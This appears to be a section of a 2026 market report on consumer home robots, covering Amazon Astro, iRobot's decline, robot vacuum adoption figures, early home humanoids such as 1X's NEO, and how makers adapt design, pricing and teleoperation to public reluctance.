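Amazon's Astro is harder to judge because Amazon has published no sales figures and the robot had no close rival to compare it with. Amazon introduced it in 2021 at $999 and sold it by invitation, so low sales could reflect the company's caution as much as public reluctance. Vice obtained internal documents in which people who had worked on Astro doubted that it could reliably recognise faces or avoid stairs. In 2023 Amazon launched a version for guarding business premises, but cancelled it less than a year later, refunded the buyers and switched the robots off. It is unclear from this history whether people distrusted Astro or thought it did too little, though Fischer and colleagues' viewers did put usability first.

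iRobot, which went bankrupt in December 2025, is the clearest case of a company losing customers to brands that were, if anything, more exposed to worries about privacy. Chinese makers had moved sooner to laser navigation and sold good machines for less. Amazon agreed in 2022 to buy iRobot for about $1.7 billion, but dropped the deal in January 2024 because it expected European regulators to block it. iRobot was left with heavy debts and falling sales, and its Chinese contract manufacturer, Picea, took it over. Meanwhile, worldwide shipments of robot vacuums rose 11% in 2024 to about 20.6 million, according to the market researcher IDC, and the Chinese firm Roborock shipped more than iRobot.

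Robot vacuums are now more widely used than any social robot has been. In Germany, 33% of people use one, seven points more than in 2024. Bitkom's *Ein Drittel gibt Haushaltsrobotern Namen* (2026) reports that 26 million people have a robot at home for vacuuming, window cleaning or mowing, and that a third of owners have given theirs a name. Pew's American figure is 13%, but it excludes vacuums without AI.

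The German figures also allow a rough test of whether people act on their stated intentions. In 2017, 15% had a household robot and another 42% could imagine using one. The 26 million owners are about 37% of Germans aged 16 and over, so ownership rose by some 22 points in nine years. If all the new owners had come from that 42%, about half of the group would have got one, which is close to Sheeran's estimate. Some of the new owners must have been doubters in 2017, so the true share is probably lower.

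Smart speakers spread partly because their makers accepted losses. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Speakers sold at or near cost were cheap enough for people to overlook their doubts. Nobody has shown that households would have bought as many at a price that also covered the cost of running the voice service.

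### Home humanoids in late 2026

Few humanoids do paid work anywhere. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate that Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, gave to Bloomberg in October. He thought about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide last year, but only the low thousands were working. Customers had bought most of the others for entertainment. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses and has a longer commercial record than most, took in $174,362 in the first half of 2026.

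The home market is at an earlier stage. Tesla has not announced a consumer price for Optimus. The Chinese carmaker Xpeng started a production line for its humanoid, Iron, in September and plans the first deliveries for 2027. NEO is the closest to reaching ordinary households, though as of September 1X had not yet introduced it in American homes.

There is no reliable public count of how many NEO robots have reached paying households, or how many have been returned. Deposits are a poor substitute because 1X's $200 deposit is refundable and only 1% of the price, so a long waiting list would measure interest more than intention to buy. One of the company's larger announced deals does not involve homes. In December 2025, 1X agreed to offer up to 10,000 humanoids over several years to businesses owned by the investment firm EQT, mainly for industrial work.

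Hiring a robot by the visit gives somewhat better evidence, because customers pay for something they have received. Tau carried out a couple of hundred cleanings in San Francisco, reaching at most about a fifth of the 1,000 households it had offered them to. At no more than $100 a visit, the cleanings would have brought in at most about $20,000, the price of one NEO. The number may be small as much because Tau lacked robots and operators as because customers were reluctant. The share of households that book again would be more informative, because it would show what people think of the service once the novelty has worn off.

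### How resistance changes what companies sell

Companies are already adjusting home robots to people's objections, although engineering limits often favor the same changes. The simplest change is to promise less. In Germany, 48% of people would use a humanoid only for simple tasks such as cleaning, and 53% worry about giving up control of their home. Of those open to having one, 87% would let it tidy up, but only 40% would want it to give first aid in an emergency. At the CES fair in January 2026, LG showed a home robot called CLOiD that was meant to fetch milk, start the washing machine and fold laundry. It has two arms but moves on wheels, so it cannot fall over as a walking robot can.

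1X's own robot, NEO, may shrink further, to just a head. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes the head sitting on a mantelpiece and controlling the house. It could not fold laundry, but there would be no risk of it crushing someone's fingers. It would also have to compete with much cheaper speakers, as Jibo did.

Makers can also change a robot's appearance. Altman Solon's respondents preferred robots with a soft look and feel to tall, imposing ones such as Optimus. NEO's padded body and knitted suit fit that preference. Optimus divided respondents and appealed strongly to men, while the softer design did well among women. However, a company that needs only a few thousand customers could sell more with a design that some people love and others hate than with one that everyone finds acceptable. In Germany, 46% would find a humanlike robot in the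 home creepy, and the same share find robots creepier the more human they look.

In Altman Solon's survey, 37% would rather buy a home robot outright and 24% would prefer a subscription. A subscription moves the financial risk of disappointment from the household to the maker. If 10% of customers cancel each month, the average customer stays for ten months (1/0.10), and 1X would collect an average of $4,990 from each, about a quarter of the purchase price. It would then have a used robot to repair and rent out again. A maker that expects the kind of abandonment de Graaf and colleagues observed therefore has good reason to prefer a sale.

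Human operators address the complaint that a robot may not be able to do the job. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reports that NEO's new hands can sense touch and control their force, but that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. An operator makes the robot more useful, and usefulness keeps people using a device, but the operator also reduces the privacy that many buyers want.
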